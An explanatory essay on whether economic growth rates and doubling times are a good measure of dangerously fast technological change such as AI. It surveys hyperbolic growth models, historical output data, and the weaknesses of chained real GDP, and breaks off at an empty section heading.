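# Are economic growth rates and doubling times the right measure of when technological change is too fast?

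## Growth rates, doubling times and the question of speed

People who worry about rapid technological change, especially artificial intelligence, often state the danger as a rate of economic growth. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Some researchers think that AI able to do most human work could push growth to 30% a year or more. In much of the debate over AI's risks, that figure, or the equivalent doubling time, is shorthand for change too fast to handle.

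If the world economy doubled in two years, growing about 41% a year, the problems would depend on where the growth came from. If the extra output were houses, clinics and solar panels of kinds that builders already know well, the problems would be congestion, a shortage of skilled workers and many people changing jobs. Growth at the same rate from machines that can design pathogens or command armies would come with quite different dangers, which might arrive well before the growth did.

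Some people think the danger depends on speed, because courts, firms, regulators and safety researchers can only work so fast, and a society that outruns them gets into trouble whatever it is building. Others think it depends on the direction of change, meaning which technologies arrive and whether the protective ones come before the dangerous ones. Still others think faster is often safer, because a slow society is exposed to existing hazards for longer and has less wealth to spend on protection. Part of this disagreement reached a wide audience in 2026, when Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, on the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Verdon's camp ("e/acc") wants progress as quickly as possible, while Buterin's ("d/acc") wants a more careful acceleration that avoids concentrated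 power and loss of control.

### What the figures measure

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Including only final goods and services prevents double counting. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker used to make it isn't counted separately. Adding up household consumption, private investment, government spending and net exports gives the same total.

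Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed. If spending rises 5% in a year while prices rise 3%, real GDP has grown about 2%. Statisticians calculate this growth by averaging the growth of individual goods, weighted by their share of spending, a method that gives odd results when new kinds of goods keep appearing. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP, and the growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises in a year. None of these definitions involves danger or technology, so a thousand dollars' worth of vaccine counts the same as a thousand dollars' worth of nerve agent.

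The doubling time is the time that a quantity takes to double. An economy growing at a constant rate g is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years, and setting that equal to 2 gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
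| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

At low growth rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage rate. This shortcut works well at 2% but badly at 30%, where it gives 2.3 years instead of about 2.6.

Doubling times are popular because they make the long-run effect of small differences in growth easy to see. The economist Michael Strain uses them this way in *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026). US productivity grew about 3% a year at the peak of the 1990s digital boom and about 1.5% after the 2008 financial crisis. If output per worker sets living standards, they double in 47 years at the slower rate and in about half that time at the faster one.

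Even slow growth compounds into a large change if it lasts. At 3.5% a year, close to the historical average for the world, output grows about thirtyfold in a century. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who thinks such an economy could not be today's economy scaled up thirty times, because there would not be enough resources to run it, so profound changes would have to happen along the way. At 30% a year, output would grow thirtyfold in 13 years. Anyone who fears what the thirtyfold economy would contain has reason to fear it at either growth rate. The slower rate would reassure only people whose sole concern is how quickly that economy arrives.

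### Frontier growth and catch-up growth

Two economies can grow at the same rate for different reasons. Frontier growth comes from new technology, while catch-up growth comes from adopting technology that richer countries already use. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1900 in the United States, which economists usually treat as the frontier. World output grows somewhat faster because poorer countries are catching up and the world's population is growing.

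Countries that are catching up can grow much faster than those at the frontier. Many have grown at double-digit rates, a point raised in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu. These countries build power stations, car plants and telephone networks that engineers elsewhere have run for decades. Their people may find the change wrenching, but others have already learned how the boilers fail and what the exhaust does to lungs, and the safety rules can be copied along with the machines. A frontier economy growing at 10% would have no such experience to copy. Past cases of 10% growth are therefore decent evidence about how much upheaval people can live through, but poor evidence about whether they can manage entirely new inventions. For 30% growth, history doesn't even show whether people could live through the upheaval.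 As the Foundation for American Innovation observes, a world economy doubling every two or three years would be without precedent even among countries catching up.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The usual explanation is a feedback loop. Davidson describes one that operated before about 1880, in which more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace human workers and researchers might restore the loop, with output buying more AI instead of feeding more people.

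The simplest hyperbolic case has output Y growing in proportion to its own square:

dY/dt = aY².

Dividing by Y shows that the growth rate at any moment is aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The time needed to go from Y to 2Y works out at 1/(2aY), which halves each time Y doubles. If the first doubling takes 4 years, the next takes 2, then 1, then six months, and the whole endless series fits within 8 years:

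4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8.

An economy growing exponentially from the same four-year doubling time would be only four times its original size by then. Growth can also become infinite in finite time with an exponent below 2. With Y raised to the power 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so if the first takes 4 years, the whole infinite series still ends within 14 years.

No actual economy becomes infinite, so something must break the pattern before the end date, though it is not obvious what. David Roodman, who studied the long-run path of world output for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, concluded that such growth is inherently unstable and that humanity's future might hold collapse as well as explosive growth.

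The early years look ordinary in the statistics. In the example with the square, output grows 14% in the first year, then 17%, 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The early rates are high, but fast-growing countries have come close to them. A single year's growth rate cannot show whether an economy is on this path or on a steady exponential one. It takes two or three successive doublings to tell, and by then most of the eight years have passed.

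### Three claims inside "too fast"

Someone who says that 30% growth would be too fast is usually claiming three things: that GDP growth tracks the pace of technological change, that faster technological change is more dangerous, and that people could use a growth threshold to decide when to act. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and much of the argument in this field comes from people attacking one claim while their opponents defend another.

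Forecasters rely most on the idea that GDP tracks technology. Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in gross world product to roughly 20–30% a year. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, has used growth rates as a proxy for how gradually advanced AI will arrive. The idea has considerable support, since rich countries have better technology than poor ones, and this century has better technology than the last. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks these are the wrong comparisons. Someone asking about the future is comparing different sets of inventions the world might develop over the same decades, and across those paths he expects GDP growth to be only weakly connected with how far useful technology has come. He grants that GDP growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world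 feels as if it is changing.

Bottlenecks also weaken the link between technological change and economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the most fragile or least replaceable part of a complicated process limits the speed of the whole. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy. Even if AI made all software free, the rest of the economy would still limit growth. On this view, AI could improve very quickly while GDP barely grew.

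The opposite mismatch is also possible. A post called *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In an invented example, if the AI part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest grows 3% a year, total growth is 4% in the first year, 10% in the fourth, 24% in the sixth and 53% in the eighth. Total growth rises only because the AI part, which grows at the same rate throughout, becomes a larger share of output. Someone who saw only the GDP figures would think that the technology had suddenly taken off.

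The argument that faster change is more dangerous is usually about whether people can adapt. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On*, describes life at a few percent of growth a year as a series of noticeable changes that people can keep up with, even if they take a few extra years to adjust. Strain accepts that faster technological advance brings more social instability and makes it harder for laid-off workers to find new jobs, though he would still welcome productivity growth of 5% or 6%. Both are describing disruption, which need not lead to catastrophe. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects), while none of them could accelerate world growth. If he is right, technology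 can make a catastrophe possible without first making faster growth possible. Pace could still matter, because slower change leaves more time to prepare, but some risks last as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, and slower change prolongs exposure to them.

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He thinks the most powerful AI will emerge in a world where strange things are already happening, so people would have some warning. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, answered that he expects growth to stay around 5% until a sudden catastrophe ends it.

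Kokotajlo's argument does not require anything so abrupt. He says that what matters for action is the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a bad outcome. New AI abilities would cause both the point of no return and the faster growth, but perhaps different abilities would cause each, and after different delays. Accelerating the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years, while winning a political struggle could take much less time. He does not claim that the point of no return must come first, only that anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why. That seems right. The growth threshold could therefore fail as a warning even if GDP followed technology perfectly and all of the danger came from speed.

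### Marker, alarm and limit

How much these doubts matter depends on what the growth figure is for. Some people use it only as a forecasting marker, a definite event that researchers with different theories can try to date. Davidson used it this way. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. If economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year for the rest of the century, no such AI could arrive in that time by her definition. So he examined whether growth above 30% was possible and found it plausible but far from certain. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Such a marker can be useful even if the danger comes earlier, provided nobody reads more into it. Kokotajlo had met people who did, and who told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance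 by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025.

An alarm has to meet a harder standard because it must go off while there is still time to act. In the hyperbolic example above, growth first crosses a 30% threshold in the fifth year, with three years left. Whether that is enough time depends on what people have to do, and in Yudkowsky's scenario the alarm never goes off.

A quantity used as a limit has to meet two further conditions. Somebody must be able to control it, and holding it down must reduce the danger. GDP is a bad candidate because governments steer it only loosely and a cap would hold back clinics along with weapons. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a proposal to slow AI down, would instead cap growth in the computing power used to train AI models. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs per year is growth of 58%, a doubling every 18 months.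 That rate would be explosive for the world economy, but it would have been a sharp slowdown for training runs, which were more than tripling in size each year at the time of the proposal.

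## How growth has accelerated over history

No one alive has seen the world's growth rate rise tenfold, but similar increases seem to have happened at least twice, after people took up farming and again after they industrialised. These increases are part of the case for thinking it could happen again. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

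### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) treats this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson uses 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. Most come from DeLong (1998), who took population estimates and inferred income per person from how fast the population was growing. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures, which are based partly on genetic evidence and begin with about ten thousand people.

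He then looked for the exponential curves that together came closest to the data. He measured the misses in logarithms, so that a 10% error counts the same in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. When he simply added the curves up, he needed four of them. He preferred a version with three, joined by a formula that economists use for combining inputs:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is plain addition. When a is large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch from one mode to the next is abrupt, while a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and improved it.

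| Mode | Doubling time (three joined curves) | Dominant from | Doubling time (four added curves) | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

Both versions miss the data by less than 2% on average. The best hyperbolic curve misses by 10% and reaches infinite output in 2004.

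In the version Hanson prefers, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster again with industry. If another growth mode brought a similar jump, the world economy would double in about two weeks. His three sample answers are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he calls remarkably precise. That precision is less impressive than it looks, because one of the three comes from comparing the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before there was any economy. When he repeats the exercise with the four added curves, the answers run from about 18 days to four years, and his preferred version fits only 8.5% better in total squared error. In another version of his abstract, Hanson says the record "weakly suggests" that the next doubling time will be measured in days, and that level of confidence seems about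 right.

The predicted dates are even less reliable. If the industrial mode lasts through as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested his method on data ending in 1900. The four-curve version forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers forecast only 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was worse at timing than at growth rates. Since he wrote, the world economy's doubling time has lengthened from roughly 15 years to about 23, although it was supposed to be shortening towards 6.3 years.

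### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves don't explain why growth should speed up at all. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a reason, based on the feedback loop between people and ideas. Using an invention doesn't use it up, so one good idea can help everyone. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. The growth rate of technology A is then proportional to population p, with g standing for each person's research productivity:

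growth rate of A = g × p

He also assumed, following Malthus, that people multiply until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore led to more people and not to richer ones. With limited land, and with α as the exponent on labour in producing output, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α).

Doubling the population should double the growth rate. Kremer tested this on 37 intervals of world population between one million BC and 1990, and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The pattern also appears before the industrial era. In his figures, population grew less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC (a doubling time of more than 95,000 years), 0.037% from then to the year 1 (about 1,900 years), and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600 (about 950 years).

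Kremer also tests this idea using regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC. If more people mean more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of land area, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into that order by chance at 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

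Kremer's simple model fails for recent decades, when population growth slowed as families grew richer. He shows that a more general version allows for this slowdown, but extending the pattern into the future then requires measuring output instead of population.

### Roodman's date for infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets the growth rate depend on world output raised to some power B, and estimates B from the data. A B of 0 would mean exponential growth, and a B of 1 would match Kremer's model. He also adds random shocks at every moment, so that a plague in one century can delay later growth. Fitting the model to output since 10,000 BC gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each time the world economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

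With B above zero, growth is hyperbolic. In the model, starting from output in 2019, the chance of avoiding infinite output is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for reaching it is 2047, give or take 16 years.

Nobody, including Roodman, expects infinite output in 2047. The tiny probability assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, which is in doubt. Chance also plays a large part in the model. When Roodman starts it in 10,000 BC instead of 2019, the median date for infinity is 1527, but one simulated history reaches infinity before 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000. An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and announced, apparently joking, that it would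 become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Roodman takes the date as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable. Inventions take time to spread, and even a small delay would keep output finite, though it might still become enormous. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turns into a collapse.

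Roodman also argues that standard growth models produce a steady 2% or 3% because their builders assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of what happens in the economy. If the model lets people invest output in technology, as they plainly do, steady growth almost never occurs. For example, if an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, and also doubles what it produces with each bundle of them, output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the next round triples both inputs and productivity, and output rises ninefold. On this view, economists should expect acceleration, and it is odd that American output per person has grown at a nearly constant 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman admits that he can't say whether those two centuries are a pause in the acceleration or a lasting change.

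### One step or a long climb?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) re-examined the data and found very little support for a long acceleration. He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that the rise continued an older trend, because a single step up from slow agricultural growth to fast industrial growth fits the data at least as well. If growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years, forecasters have some reason to expect further acceleration, but they have much less if the change happened only once.

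Garfinkel fitted an equation like Kremer's to population data from before 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, so the data don't show whether growth was accelerating. He adds that this result hardly matters because the data are so poor. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

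He supports the idea of a step by pointing to the many differences between farming and industrial societies. Before industry, energy came mostly from plants and muscles, news travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, few people could read, and organised research contributed almost nothing. In modern history, growth has also surged in many countries once they got rid of some obstacle, such as a bad government, and similar obstacles may have held back the whole pre-modern world.

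Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thinks the long list of differences weakens the case for a step, since someone then has to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel replied that historians can know that things changed in the same few centuries without knowing why. Christiano also offered a rough check. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous ten thousand years would have produced a rise of about 13,000-fold. Nobody thinks it rose nearly that much, so growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But he concedes that the check depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If that estimate is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the implied earlier rise is about 100-fold, which is far easier to believe.

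In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman concedes that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, and he gives real weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. He objects to the focus on whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to size, since any exponent above zero eventually leads to the same explosion. He also points out that Hanson's modes don't avoid this explosion, because if the next mode doubled output every couple of weeks, the one after that could follow within days.

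Garfinkel seems right that the evidence from before 1500 is too weak to show that growth accelerated smoothly. His conclusion still allows for another step up in growth. Christiano says his own reading of the history is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers already far from assuming that the future will look like the recent past. But the recent past is still some evidence. A comment under Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. The commenter thinks growth may already have peaked.

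### Where the old figures come from

Hanson, Kremer and Roodman rely on overlapping data, so their findings aren't three independent pieces of evidence. Hanson's output series is based on the population figures that Kremer used, and Roodman's starts from the same four million people in 10,000 BC, each with an income of $400 a year. Most of those population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky."

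The income figures are no more reliable. The usual source is the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Its latest release puts income per head in the year 1 at $1,407 in Roman Italy and $1,116 in Egypt, in 2011 dollars. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, all of the project's estimates for that year rest on a single 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. For Roman Egypt between the middle of the first century and the middle of the second, they had only one wheat price. For unskilled wages, they had two sets of papyri and an imperial price edict from the year 301.

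From this fragmentary evidence, Scheidel and Friesen estimated that the average person consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year. Subsistence takes about 390 kg. If subsistence is worth $400 in 1990 dollars, then 680 kg is worth about $700, or $1,116 in 2011 dollars. Their estimate was for the middle of the second century, but the Maddison Project uses it for the year 1.

Converting Roman wheat into modern dollars also requires an assumption about prices. The Maddison Project assumes that the relative prices of goods within each country have never changed. That can't be true of an economy that went from oil lamps to electric light, and the error grows as the dates being compared get further apart.

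In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's book, Gregory Clark called its numbers for the years before 1820 "fictions". He objected mainly to the income of $400, or something very close to it, that Maddison gave almost every society in the year 1000 without saying why. At 1990 American prices, $400 would buy three-quarters of a kilo of bread a day, or about 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. Anthropologists who recorded what surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators eat found a median of 2,340 calories a day, many of them from meat. English farm labourers in the 1440s earned the equivalent of 9 kg of bread a day, about six times what Maddison's subsistence income implies. Clark says that if Maddison had chosen $700 instead of $400, his figures would have shown no growth between the year 1 and 1820.

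Maddison's defenders reply that putting numbers on the past forces historians to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. In 2015, for example, the project replaced the British figures Clark had criticised with new ones by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues. Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that newer work puts Europe's income per head in 1500 above $1,000, where Maddison had $771. The higher figure implies faster growth in the late Middle Ages and slower growth from 1500 to 1800. Felice still objected that the project ignored changes in relative prices.

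Uncertainty about past incomes matters less for acceleration over the very long run than Clark's language suggests. In Roodman's series, world output rose more than 400-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, mostly because there were more people, and an error of two or three times in income per head would not hide that rise. The uncertainty matters a good deal over the last two thousand years. If Clark is right that ordinary people in 1400 lived about as well as those in 1800, pre-industrial growth was flatter than Maddison thought and the break after 1800 was sharper, which is closer to Garfinkel's single step than to Roodman's long climb.

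### How late the break appears in the figures

England has perhaps the best records of any pre-industrial economy, yet historians still dispute whether its income per head grew at all between 1209 and 1800. Even in Britain, which industrialised first, growth during the industrial revolution looks modest. The economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley put the growth of British output at about 0.7% a year from 1700 to 1780, about 1.3% from 1780 to 1801, and just under 2% from 1801 to 1831. Because population was also rising fast, output per head grew only about half a percent a year in the last of those periods. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated output growth at about 2% and 3% a year for the two later periods, so scholars were still revising the estimates by about a third nearly two centuries after the event.

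World figures show the change even later. In a test published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted his growth model only to data up to 1700 and used it to forecast output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. So even someone in 1700 with a modern growth model and better statistics than anyone then had would have put the chance of so much growth at about one in twenty. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

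Kremer ran a standard statistical test for a break in 1800 and found one only when he left out the decades after 1960. The next transition Hanson imagines would be just as hard to see coming. In his example, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, hardly enough to notice in either year. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in all of history up to 2040.

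Other kinds of evidence might have given earlier warning. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, which Garfinkel summarises, expanding trade pushed up English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it worth inventing machines to save labour. If Allen is right, an observer in 1750 would have learned more from wages and coal prices than from any estimate of output. But that observer would have needed a reason to single out journals in advance because, as Hanson says, many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and almost all of them slow down before they change it.

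### Few cases, and no measure of danger

The only two clear accelerations on record came with farming and industry, and historians can date only one of them to within a century. We can infer from two cases that the growth rate can change enormously, but not how often it does so or how large the next change would be. People survived both, but this is only mildly reassuring because neither farming nor the early factories gave anyone the means to kill everybody.

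The growth series were never meant to measure danger. They reflect disasters only after people have died, and they don't reflect a new ability to cause one. Kremer's growth rates drop to zero or below for the Mongol conquests, when China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million, and for the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. In his table, world population grows 1.3% a year in the 1940s, 1.8% in the 1950s and 2% in the 1960s, the fastest in a million years, even though governments were building the first nuclear arsenals in those decades.

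## Why real GDP can misstate technological change

Better records would fix much of what is wrong with ancient output figures, but even perfect records would leave a problem that affects last year's GDP as much as Roman Egypt's. Adding together haircuts, aspirin and software requires deciding how much each counts, and statisticians weight them by how much people spend on each. This works well for comparing one year with the next. Over decades of invention, it can produce a low growth rate for an economy whose technology is advancing very rapidly, or a high one for an economy whose people would have been better off if it had developed differently.

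### Adding up unlike goods

The spending-weighted average that statisticians use for real growth is

g = Σ sᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and sᵢ is its share of spending, with the shares adding up to 1. If bread takes 20% of spending, baking 1% more bread adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Because the shares change, statisticians keep updating them and link each year's growth to the last by multiplying, which they call chaining. For example, growth of 3% followed by 2% makes the economy 1.03 × 1.02 = 1.0506 times as large.

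The weights matter most when a price changes sharply. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) uses the example of an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, each selling for $1 a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen only from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%. The official American method takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here makes output about twice as large.

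### The transistor argument

Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, was puzzled that American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guessed that his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He reasoned that output measured at 1960 prices should therefore have grown by a factor of hundreds.

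Wentworth's explanation is that economists value past output at recent prices. His rough guess is that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of about a trillion since 1960. At today's prices, all the transistors in the world in 1960 were worth almost nothing, and a huge increase in their number adds little to growth. Things that are still expensive, such as houses, get most of the weight. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly measures the goods that technology has changed least. If he is right, a smooth GDP curve is not evidence that technology advances smoothly, and GDP could stay smooth through a sudden jump in AI.

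American statisticians switched from fixed prices to chaining in 1996, and nearly all rich countries have done the same. Chaining gives the extra computers of 1985 the weight that computers had that year, when they were expensive, so the computer revolution did enter the growth figures while it was happening. Wentworth mentions chaining in his post and, after experimenting with it, still thinks his conclusion roughly holds over long periods. His reason is that rapid progress in one industry lifts GDP growth for a few years, and then the industry's prices fall so far that its weight shrinks.

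Computing's weight in GDP growth falls only if people spend a smaller share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), reports that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3%. With a weight of 3%, a doubling of computing in one year would add roughly three percentage points to growth. That would be remarkable for the economy, but GDP growth would still be a poor measure of how much computing had changed.

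The low weight is partly justified, since nobody is a trillion times better off because of cheap transistors. The few available in 1960 did work that people valued highly, while the latest billion in a phone may only sharpen its photographs. Using old prices would also give absurd results. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's juice prices would be astronomical, but the main benefit would be free juice for people at the beach. Wentworth agrees that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure how much people have gained. His argument works better as a warning that steady GDP growth can hide large technological changes. According to Conversable Economist, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American incomes kept growing at their usual 2% a year.

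### When growth tracks welfare

Chained growth is an exact measure of welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that the share of spending on each good doesn't change with income. Under these conditions, someone with ten times your income would buy ten times as much of everything, including bread and haircuts.

In mathematical terms, it is possible to rank bundles of goods with a function U that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Shoppers buy each good until its price is proportional to the extra U that one more unit gives them, written Uᵢ. Good i's share of spending is then Uᵢxᵢ / U, where xᵢ is its quantity, and so

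g = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ / U) gᵢ = growth rate of U.

If people consume everything they produce, real GDP growth is then the growth rate of something they want more of. U only ranks bundles, so doubling U does not mean people are twice as happy. U also depends only on what people have now, not on how they came to have it.

Neither condition is true of real people. They want different things, and, as Trammell says, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Without these conditions, U does not exist, so the economy has no true size that GDP could measure more accurately with better data.

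### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example begins with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets. After the first few performances, the supply of quartets grows 1% a year, while food continues to grow at 5%. Growth now depends on how people divide their spending:

| Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
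| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 1.8% |
| approaching 100% | approaching 1.0% |

In this example the quartets' share does approach 100%. People can enjoy only so much food, so the value of an extra meal falls quickly as food becomes abundant. Quartets stay relatively scarce, so their price rises compared with food, and people spend more and more of their money on them.

At every date, people have the same amount of food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music. They are better off, even though their economy grows more slowly.

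Suppose the quartets last for ten years, during which GDP growth averages 3%, and then disappear. Food output grows 63% over the decade, just as it would in an economy that never had quartets, where GDP would also grow 63%. The economy that had them records 34% growth before they disappear, and losing them can only reduce that figure. Both economies end up with the same amount of food and no music, but one has a smaller measured GDP because it used to have quartets.

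Economists call this path dependence, and it can also arise from the order in which goods improve. If plentiful food makes people spend a larger share of their money on music, a boom in music adds more to GDP when it comes after a boom in food than when it comes before. Two countries could therefore start with the same goods and finish with the same goods, yet have different growth rates in between.

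### Explosive technology with steady GDP

Trammell goes further and argues that technology could accelerate enormously without any acceleration in GDP. Books roughly illustrate how. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its supply has effectively become infinite. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of Chaucer.

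His model has an endless series of goods, and good n becomes free at time n. Until then, one unit of money buys 1/i units of the good, where i is the time left before it becomes free, so the amount that money buys grows at an accelerating pace. The satisfaction anyone gets from a quantity x of a good is 1 − e^(−x), so even an infinite supply of one good provides a satisfaction of only 1.

With a budget chosen to keep the algebra simple, people buy −ln(i) units of each good that is less than one unit of time from becoming free, and none of the goods further off. The good's share of spending works out at −4i ln(i). That share is zero when the good first becomes worth buying, rises to a peak, and falls back to zero as the good becomes free. Over the same period, the quantity people buy grows at the rate −1/(i ln(i)), which becomes infinite at the end. Multiplying the share by the growth rate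 gives each good's contribution to GDP growth:

−4i ln(i) × −1/(i ln(i)) = 4.

Adding this up over all the goods people are buying, from i = 0 to i = 1, gives GDP growth of 4, or 400% per unit of time, forever. If the unit of time is a century, this is about 4% a year, which would look ordinary. Yet every good's supply eventually explodes, and each century another whole range of goods becomes free to everyone. GDP growth stays constant because each good's supply explodes just as people stop spending money on it.

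Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since families became smaller. Before then, growth mostly meant more people eating the same kinds of food, whereas afterwards it increasingly meant new kinds of goods. If he is right, the two centuries of steady growth that puzzled Roodman are weak evidence about the pace of invention.

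He also suggests why a burst of invention might slow GDP growth in practice. Researchers who have more products to improve can give less time to each. New products are also expensive at first and made in small numbers, so manufacturers get less practice making them, and output may grow more slowly than for established products.

### After full automation

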